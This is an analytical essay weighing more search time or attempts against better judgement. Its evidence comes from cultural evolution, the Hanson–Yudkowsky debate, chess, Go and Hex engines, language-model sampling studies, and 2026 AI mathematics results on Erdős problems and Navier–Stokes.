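Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have built nuclear reactors, but they had modern brains long before they built the first one in 1942. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to techniques that each generation copies, alters slightly and passes on. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died of malnutrition in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent, but they lacked local knowledge, including how to prepare a fern called nardoo properly as food.

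Henrich illustrates the argument with two imaginary populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has a one in ten chance of working out an invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a one in a thousand chance, but has ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. In the long run, about 18 per cent of the Geniuses and 99.9 per cent of the Butterflies have the invention, even though the Geniuses are a hundred times better at inventing.

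The example counts how many people have the invention, not how soon someone first thinks of it. Suppose each population has a thousand members and the invention is a million times harder. The Geniuses then wait about 10,000 generations for their first inventor, and the Butterflies wait about a million. But the Geniuses will probably lose the invention, because each has only one friend, who has an even chance of learning it, so an inventor passes it on to half a person on average. A Butterfly inventor passes it on to five people on average, so it spreads.

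So the Geniuses do better on a single hard step, and the Butterflies do better on a long series of steps that build on one another, at least if they can manage each step. Culture preserves partial successes among ideas, as selection does among mutations. This is a serious problem for the view that better brains explain all of human technology, because much of what looks like the effect of individual intelligence may come from people building on earlier work.

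Yudkowsky addressed the same difficulty in 2013. He says that to the extent writing and large populations explain why people have nuclear weapons, bigger brains and better mental processes do not. He replies that these two sets of causes depend on each other. Even if someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, "even in a million years". He also allows that the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a threshold, and that crossing it may have been a one-time gain.

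### Jumps in growth rates

Fifteen years earlier, Robin Hanson had made culture part of his case against a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had claimed that nature contains no intelligences that improve themselves. In *Singularity*, a mailing-list post of 10 September, Hanson (1998) replied that human genes had changed little in the last 50,000 years, but human cultures had changed a great deal by determining what adults teach the young. He wrote that these cultures were as "self-enhancing" as anyone could wish.

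He added that past breakthroughs had raised growth rates, not caused sudden jumps in level. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years, for example. History might suggest that growth will speed up again, but he thought this fell far short of supporting "AI gods in a few weeks".

The distinction matters for the million-year claim. If a population that doubles every 10,000 years begins to double every 1,000, a hundredfold increase takes about 6,600 years instead of 66,000. The number of years saved increases the further ahead one looks, but the growth is still only ten times faster. To fit a million years of the old growth into one year, the growth rate would have to rise a millionfold.

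Yudkowsky answered the same day that the history has the wrong structure. Evolution raised intelligence, and intelligence raised culture and population, but intelligence did not speed up evolution or raise itself. A seed AI would use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He wrote this as *y*′ = P(*y*), meaning that the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. He offered the equation to show that the analogies were wrong, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He also thought Hanson was looking at too short a period, since there were no large evolutionary gains after the Cro-Magnons.

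Yudkowsky is right that people have never been able to use what they learn to give themselves larger brains or faster nerve cells. This weakens Hanson's inference from past growth to the growth of AI. But we also can't use a history without this feedback to show that adding it would produce a jump in levels. Yudkowsky's point also doesn't fully answer the argument about culture, since writing and schooling do make people better at improving writing and schooling, and growth still stayed gradual.

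How much credit individual intelligence deserves depends on what one holds fixed. Henrich and Hanson compare people today with people 50,000 years ago, holding brains roughly fixed, so culture accounts for almost all of the difference and individual intelligence for very little. (Yudkowsky mentions evidence that human genes have changed faster since farming began, but he suspects that much of the change concerns things like digesting milk and wheat.) The comparison that favours Yudkowsky holds culture fixed and varies the brain. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would have raised a child. She learned to say about four words, since access to human culture did little for her without the brain to absorb it.

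Because the two factors multiply each other, a percentage split between them means little. The ape comparison does suggest that a brain change that looks anatomically modest can make possible work that no amount of time would otherwise have completed. If that change mattered mainly because it let knowledge accumulate, somewhat better brains would improve an ability people already have, without repeating the leap. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed every such threshold, or has got more than a little way past the ones it has crossed. The evidence is thin because only one species has made this leap.

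## Chess, Go and Hex programs: longer search or better judgement

Board games, unlike evolution, let researchers test directly whether more time or better judgement helps more. Programmers can double a chess program's search time, or keep the time fixed and improve its judgement, and then compare the results over thousands of games. For these games, people have measured how much extra search time a given improvement in judgement can replace.

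A game tree contains every position that could follow from the present one, with a branch for each legal move. A program's search depth is the number of turns it looks ahead, counting both players' turns. Chess games are too long to follow to the end, so where the search stops, the program applies an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates who is winning without looking further. It then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move. The program plays better if it searches deeper, evaluates more accurately or spends less of its search on bad moves.

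### How a good choice of moves shrinks the tree

A player in the middle of a chess game has roughly 35 legal moves, so a program looking eight turns ahead has to examine 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. If it needed to consider only six moves per turn, it would examine 6^8, or about 1.7 million. At a million positions a second, the full search would take 26 days and the narrower one 1.7 seconds. Looking twelve turns ahead would take 107,000 years with the full search and 36 minutes with the narrower one.

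The six comes from alpha-beta pruning, a method chess programs have used for over half a century. The program abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. If the program always tries the best move first, it examines about as many positions as if each turn offered only the square root of 35 moves, or about six. It still reaches the same answer as the full search. At eight turns, pruning can be worth about 1.3 million times as much time. That gain depends on the program being good at guessing which move is best, and there is no gain if it always tries the worst move first.

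*Useful data*, a page of measurements from the developers of the free chess engine Stockfish, lists how many positions different versions examined to reach a nominal depth of 49 from the starting position. Version 10 (2018) examined 121 billion and version 17 (2024) examined 357 million, 338 times fewer. The effective branching factor, the number that gives the count of positions when raised to the power of the depth, fell only from 1.68 to 1.49. This small reduction compounds over 49 levels of depth, as small improvements do in the problem of 145 steps.

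However, 338 is an overestimate of the improvement, because newer versions reach a given depth partly by skipping more moves. Comparing programs at equal depth can be misleading. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a set of tests on a chess programmer's website, ProDeo, a much older design, scored 92 per cent against Stockfish 8 when both were limited to a depth of four, but 30 per cent when both were limited to twelve. A fairer measure is how much time the weaker program needs to play as well as the stronger one.

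### What more thinking time buys

Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

In 2018 rebel13.nl played Stockfish 9 against a copy of itself with twice the time. At 15 seconds for 40 moves, doubling the time was worth 109 points. At two minutes it was worth 66, and at 20 minutes 45, though the last figure comes from 100 games and could easily be off by 30 or 40 points. *Useful data* reports the same pattern for eight times the time, which was worth about 393 points in games of ten seconds a side and 218 in games of a minute.

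Some of this decline comes from the way Elo treats draws, which become more common as play improves. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that the gain per doubling shrinks much less if draws are excluded. But the rebel13.nl results suggest that the decline is partly real. At 15 seconds, the copy with more time won about five games for every one it lost, while at two minutes it won only about three.

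The Stockfish developers also measured how much strength is lost by splitting a search across processor threads instead of running one thread for longer. Eight threads running for a minute gained 179 points over one thread, while one thread given eight times as long gained 218. At 73 points per doubling of time, using eight threads was as good as giving one thread about five and a half times as long.

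### Converting better judgement into time

Once the value of a doubling is known, any gain in rating can be converted into time:

equivalent multiple of time = 2^(rating gain / gain per doubling)

In August 2020 the developers replaced Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function with a small neural network. They trained the network on a moderately deep search's evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined only about half as many positions a second as the old one.

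The table converts those 93 points using the rebel13.nl figures for Stockfish 9.

| Time for 40 moves | Gain from doubling the time | Time equivalent of 93 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 109 | 1.8 times |
| 1 minute | 83 | 2.2 times |
| 2 minutes | 66 | 2.7 times |
| 20 minutes | 45 | 4.2 times |

These multiples already account for the network's slower speed. In the fastest games, each position examined with the network was worth three to four examined without it.

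The lower rows use the same 93-point gain for longer games, an assumption that seems roughly right. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a list of engine ratings, rates the first release with the network 168 points above its predecessor in short games and 90 points above it in very long ones.

In a later test that needed no conversion, the developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, released three years earlier, and gave the older version extra time to find how much it needed to match the newer one. It needed about six times as long in games of ten seconds a side, and about sixteen times as long in games of a minute. The developers extrapolated the second figure, because Stockfish 14 was still behind with eight times as long, the largest multiple they played. On one set of openings, Stockfish 17's lead at equal time was almost the same in both kinds of game, at 165 and 164 points. The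 multiple rose because extra time helped Stockfish 14 less in the longer games.

The same thing seems to happen with individual improvements. In the forum post *Stockfish TI is coming*, Stefan Pohl discussed a network that takes account of which pieces are under threat. It slowed the engine severely, but its advantage grew with thinking time. Stockfish's developers put version 18, released in January 2026 with this kind of network, up to 46 points above version 17, and version 19, released later that year, up to 44 points above version 18. If doubling the thinking time still adds about 40 points, as it did for Stockfish 14 in one-minute games, the two releases together add at most as much strength as about five times the thinking time. The gain may be smaller, since the Computer Chess Index puts version 18 only 10 to 31 points above version 17.

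Several years of work by many skilled people have therefore produced improvements worth multiples of about two to sixteen. These gains are useful but far short of a million, perhaps partly because chess engines already had the biggest ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning.

### Training against search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex because changing the size of the board changes the difficulty. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and played them against one another. He also tested the best of them against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards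 of up to 9×9.

Jones then varied how many positions the programs searched before each move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, a program given ten times as much training compute could play as well with about a fifteenth of the search. Training improves the network's judgement of each position, so better judgement was directly replacing thinking time. This exchange ends when a program searches only one position, which a program starting from 512 reaches after a little more than two fifteenfold reductions.

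The exchange surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play through search during a game would take much less compute than improving it through training, because search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all possible positions. But a developer trains a program once, while the program has to search again at every move of every game, so more training makes sense for a program that will play many games.

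Jones also found that a program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Similarly, if one player draws twice as many random numbers as the other, that player has the highest number two thirds of the time. More compute in Hex might therefore work like drawing more strategies from the same pool, though he warned that the matching result could be a coincidence.

He looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight, but strength improved smoothly throughout. This counts against the idea that bottlenecks are common, at least in small games with simple rules. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that strength also rose with training compute at similar rates in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not unique to Hex.

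### Chess without looking ahead

A chess network can also play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict those evaluations. To play, the program chooses the legal move that the network scores highest.

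The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It cannot have relied on memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. In the researchers' own tournament, Stockfish was 412 points stronger with 50 milliseconds a move. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a good approximation of its teacher but could not fully match it.

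The network's judgement also took a lot of computing time to produce, since Stockfish's evaluations took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor thread. A strong player who chooses a good move at a glance is presumably also relying on years of earlier calculation. Quality in these programs comes partly from time already spent computing, so quality and time are not independent.

Search still helped programs that already had good judgement. The network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had a tournament rating of 2418 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and looked no further. With a search of 400 simulations, its rating was 2858.

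In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Stockfish also played better when it could concentrate the same amount of time on the promising moves. Its rating was 224 points higher with 1.5 seconds for the whole position than with 50 milliseconds for each of about 30 legal moves, which also comes to 1.5 seconds.

### Blocked positions

A longer search helps only if it reaches something that corrects the evaluation. It doesn't help in a chess fortress, where the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can never break in. Suppose locked pawns stretch across the whole board and one player has an extra rook that cannot get past them. The evaluation function counts the rook as an advantage. Ten turns later the rook is still useless, so searching ten turns further gives the same wrong answer.

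The rules do eventually settle the matter, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side with no capture or pawn move. That is 100 turns away. Even at Stockfish 17's effective branching factor of 1.49, searching 100 turns would take more than 10^17 positions. A machine that examined 500 million a second would need over a decade. (This is a crude estimate, since blocked positions offer fewer moves and programs reuse earlier results. On the other hand, the stronger side can often restart the count by giving up a pawn.)

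A person who notices that nothing can get through a fortress does not need to look 100 turns ahead. Some networks seem to have learned something similar. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that correctly evaluated a fortress position as a draw and found the only move that saved the game. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than its predecessors. They credit refinements to the search, including one that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found while searching, but give no separate figures for the improvement on fortresses.

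### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a new program solely to beat it, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training. The new program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

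The researchers then gave KataGo more search, which they measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost most of its games.

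The extra search did reduce KataGo's deficit, from about 620 Elo points to about 160 over eleven doublings, or about 40 points per doubling. If that rate continued, KataGo would need about sixteen times more search, or well over half a day per move, to win half its games. With only 50 games at each of the higher settings, this is a guess, but it suggests that closing the gap through search was possible, though extremely inefficient.

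By contrast, people can easily teach a beginner to defend against the attack. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method from the program's games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

More search helped so little because KataGo evaluates the new positions with the same faulty judgement. Its ten million visits are much like a researcher's ten million attempts at the 145-step problem, all repeating the same mistake.

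From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, a new version beat the original attacker in all 50 of their games, using only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. Using a slightly different form of the ring, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move and 17.5 per cent when KataGo used 100,000.

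Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- KataGo's developer had continued the special training, but a new attacker beat the network of May 2024 in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. The final attacker won 42 per cent at the same number of visits.
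- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. An attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games, again at 65,536 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any particular attack also took little compute. But KataGo learned each variation separately, although people find them nearly identical and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues suspected that this was because KataGo learned only from games against itself, where its opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it.

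This supports one part of the million-year claim, since even a thousand times as much thinking can be a poor substitute for a missing concept. It gives less support to the idea that slightly more *general* intelligence would supply the concept. KataGo was already far better at Go than the amateurs who could defend against the attack, and improvements that made it stronger overall did not remove the fault. The results also don't fit the single scale assumed by Elo ratings and by most talk of someone being "slightly more intelligent", because the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo could beat any professional, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

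### Known rules and cheap trials

Board games differ from research in ways that affect the value of both longer search and better judgement. The rules of a board game are complete and known, so a program can work out the exact consequences of a move without a physical experiment. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a cell. Every game also ends in a result that nobody disputes, while scientists may argue for years over whether an experiment worked.

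Trials also take very little time and computing power. Jones's program learned to play nearly perfect 9×9 Hex in under three hours on one graphics card. A laboratory that needs a week for each experiment can run only 52 a year.

Good judgement could be more valuable in a laboratory science than in games, because a bad choice wastes a week in the laboratory but only a microsecond in a chess engine. But slow trials also make good judgement harder to acquire, since these programs developed theirs through millions of quick ones. Either effect could be larger, so a sixteenfold exchange rate between search and judgement in chess could be too high or too low for a laboratory science.

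## Language models: more attempts or a better model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A user who needs a better answer can run the model again or switch to a better model. Comparing these options shows how many extra attempts a weaker model needs to match a better one. The tasks used are closer to research than board games are, and include fixing real software and working on unsolved mathematics problems.

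### What repeated attempts add

Coverage, also written pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability *q* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Coverage is the average of this chance over all the problems.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of issues from real software projects that a model solves by editing the code so that the project's own tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time,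 which used stronger models, solved 43 per cent.

Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software framework, solved 26.7 per cent for $51. Newer models perform far better than all of these, but the results still show the benefits and limits of extra attempts.

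If the DeepSeek model had had the same 15.9 per cent chance of solving each issue on every attempt, 17 attempts would have solved about 95 per cent of them. After 250 attempts, 44 per cent were still unsolved, so the model's chance on many issues must have been close to zero. The gap between the actual result and what equal chances would produce is wider for Gemma-2B, a small model that Brown and colleagues tried on competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02 per cent of them with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, when equal chances would have produced about 86 per cent. The eight models in the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training included less code.

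For models of the same family, the curves of coverage against attempts had much the same shape on a logarithmic scale, but the better models' curves lay further to the left. Because a shift on a logarithmic scale is a multiplication, using a better model was equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a roughly constant factor, whatever the coverage. For a fixed amount of computation, the better choice of model depended on the task. The smaller of two Llama 3 models had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, because it could make more attempts, but the larger one nearly always did better on competitive programming.

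### Picking out the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt gives a right answer, but that answer still has to be identified. A verifier, such as a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs, does this. On a set of mathematics problems without a verifier, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. When they had to choose one answer, either by taking the most common or by having another model score the candidates, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy at best from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

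Most verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. Someone who keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer will end up with a right one with probability

*q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If *f* is 5 per cent and the model is right 2 per cent of the time, the accepted answer is right only 29 per cent of the time, however many attempts the user makes. A model that is right half the time does better with a single unchecked attempt.

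Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this on programming tasks in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They checked programs against both the ordinary tests for each task and more thorough ones, and found that weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. A weak enough model could therefore never match one attempt by a strong model, however many attempts it made. When wrong answers were also penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. This is a serious objection to relying on more attempts in most of science, where nothing resembles a perfect test. It matters much less in formal mathematics, where a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof.

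### Whether training adds ability or reliability

Some improvements to a language model may only reduce the number of attempts it needs to solve a problem. Developers often start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more likely to find answers they could already reach, but had made some other answers harder to find.

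One reply was that many of the base models' successes were lucky. In one competition often used as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand blind guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their lead at large numbers of attempts. In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It solved some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

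Both replies are persuasive, but they don't show that Yue and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested. Short training seems to have mainly made models more reliable, which a user could also have achieved with a few hundred attempts and a good verifier. On at least some tasks, longer training seems to have produced gains that more attempts could not match.

### How reliability compounds

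Reliability is harder to replace when a task has many steps and no intermediate checks, as in the 145-step example. Setting the chance of completing *n* steps, *p*^*n*, equal to one half gives the length of task that a model completes half the time:

*n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

The last column of the table gives the expected number of attempts at a task of 693 steps.

| *p* | Steps completed half the time | Attempts needed for 693 steps |
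|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 2.7 quadrillion |
| 0.99 | 69 | about 1,060 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2 |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a one-step test, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Akshit Sinha and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that short tests can therefore make progress look slow when it isn't. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came up, which required only accuracy, not planning or outside knowledge. Larger models stayed correct for many more steps than small ones, even when the small ones were almost perfect on the first step.

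The experiment also showed that *p* isn't constant. Models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. A model that gets worse during a task does worse than the table predicts, which makes extra time an even poorer substitute for a better model.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same arithmetic in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) to study agents, which are models that act in many steps and can use tools. He found that their results fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of a task fairly well, with task length measured by how long a person takes. At a constant failure rate, an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 19 minutes 80 per cent of the time and 52-second tasks 99 per cent of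 the time. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would imply. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their own mistakes, which would have the same effect as an intermediate check.

### Two hours against thirty-two

People also gained more than AI agents from extra time in *RE-Bench* (2024), a comparison by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The human experts and the agents worked on the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

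The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, which probably explains their early lead, but they gained less from each extra hour. A forecast that converted the two-hour result into researcher-years would have been badly wrong about the 32-hour result, because the amount of expert work that an hour of agent work could replace changed with the time allowed.

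Those agents used models from 2024. By 2026 some agents could work productively for much longer. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, one attempt at an unsolved mathematics problem succeeded after 41 hours and another after 84. No human experts worked on the same problems for as long, so these successes don't show whether people still gain more from extra time.

### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

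Those attempts were part of a project by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose the 68 he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still unsolved. A model had to prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

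Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The test probably understates models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive from scratch a deep result that the shorter proof could cite.

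GPT-6 Astra accidentally got nearly twice the intended budget, because Epoch did not yet know its prices and used those of another model. Its unsuccessful attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572. With the larger budget, Astra solved one more problem, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count this solution in the official score.

They also ran further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

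| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Spending about eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems. Adamczewski and Bloom take this as a sign that spending more finds more solutions, which is true of the last three problems in the table.

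The other 63 problems give less reason for optimism. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five each, and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 5 per cent per attempt, the probability of 172 failures would have been about 1 in 7,000. The chance could still have been 1 per cent, which would produce 172 failures 18 per cent of the time. In that case, a hundred more attempts at each problem might have solved many of them, at about $50,000 per problem. If the chance was effectively zero, the extra attempts would have solved nothing. Astra made too few attempts at each problem to distinguish these two cases.

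### A better model and 722 manuscripts

Twelve of the 63 problems were solved soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, up from the five Astra solved in Epoch's first tests. Astra had made repeated attempts at all but seven of the 63 problems it failed to solve, so it had failed more than once on at least five of the twelve newly solved problems.

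Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together in early October. They were written by an unreleased model that the company had already used on a famous problem about fluids. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to the company, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

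If this is accurate, a better model solved in hours problems on which the previous one had failed repeatedly with budgets of hundreds of dollars. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence for the million-year claim that language models have provided. But the three-hour average covers all the published results, and the Erdős problems may have taken much longer. The average also leaves out failed attempts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families, or roughly one for every eleven problems. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test, because OpenAI had released neither the model nor the prompts.

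Some of the manuscripts have also been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many but not all, and acknowledged that the rest may contain errors. The panel of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings. The Erdős solutions that Epoch links to have Lean proofs, so they are better verified than the collection as a whole.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

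The problem about fluids is whether, according to the Navier–Stokes equations, a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the company's model had proved that the speed can become unlimited when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem allows such a force.

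About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once, and they finished 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person speaking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 5,000 years to say as much. This estimate assumes three words for every four tokens and does not measure how useful the words were. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

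So the effort combined a better model with a huge amount of work, and OpenAI has not said what 10,000 copies of an earlier model could do. People also helped choose the direction. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others. The company had started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests the problems are within reach.

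The proof seems likely to be correct, though questions about it remain. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page paper was technically right but had learned little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In September, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay institute had not accepted the result. This is little reason to doubt the proof, since the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication.

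On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge admits he does not yet understand. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a Navier–Stokes solution that needs no outside force.

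Reports conflict on how far others have checked the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes specialists in computer-checked mathematics certifying it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that the Lean statement of either problem matches the original problem. Lean can't check this because it tests only whether the code proves the statement at the top of the file.

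The value of a proof that nobody understands depends on why people wanted it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a correct proof would establish all of them, even if nobody could explain it. Buckmaster had hoped that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows. A proof that mathematicians can't learn from doesn't provide those tools, so that bottleneck remains until somebody works out the ideas.

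### Hard problems and neglected ones

A problem can remain open for decades because everyone who tries it fails, or because few people try. Only problems that remain open for the first reason are good evidence for the million-year claim. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were straightforward variations on known techniques. Bloom makes exceptions for three, which were famous and the subject of numerous papers. He estimates that before the test began, AI systems had solved between three and five problems as significant as his 68.

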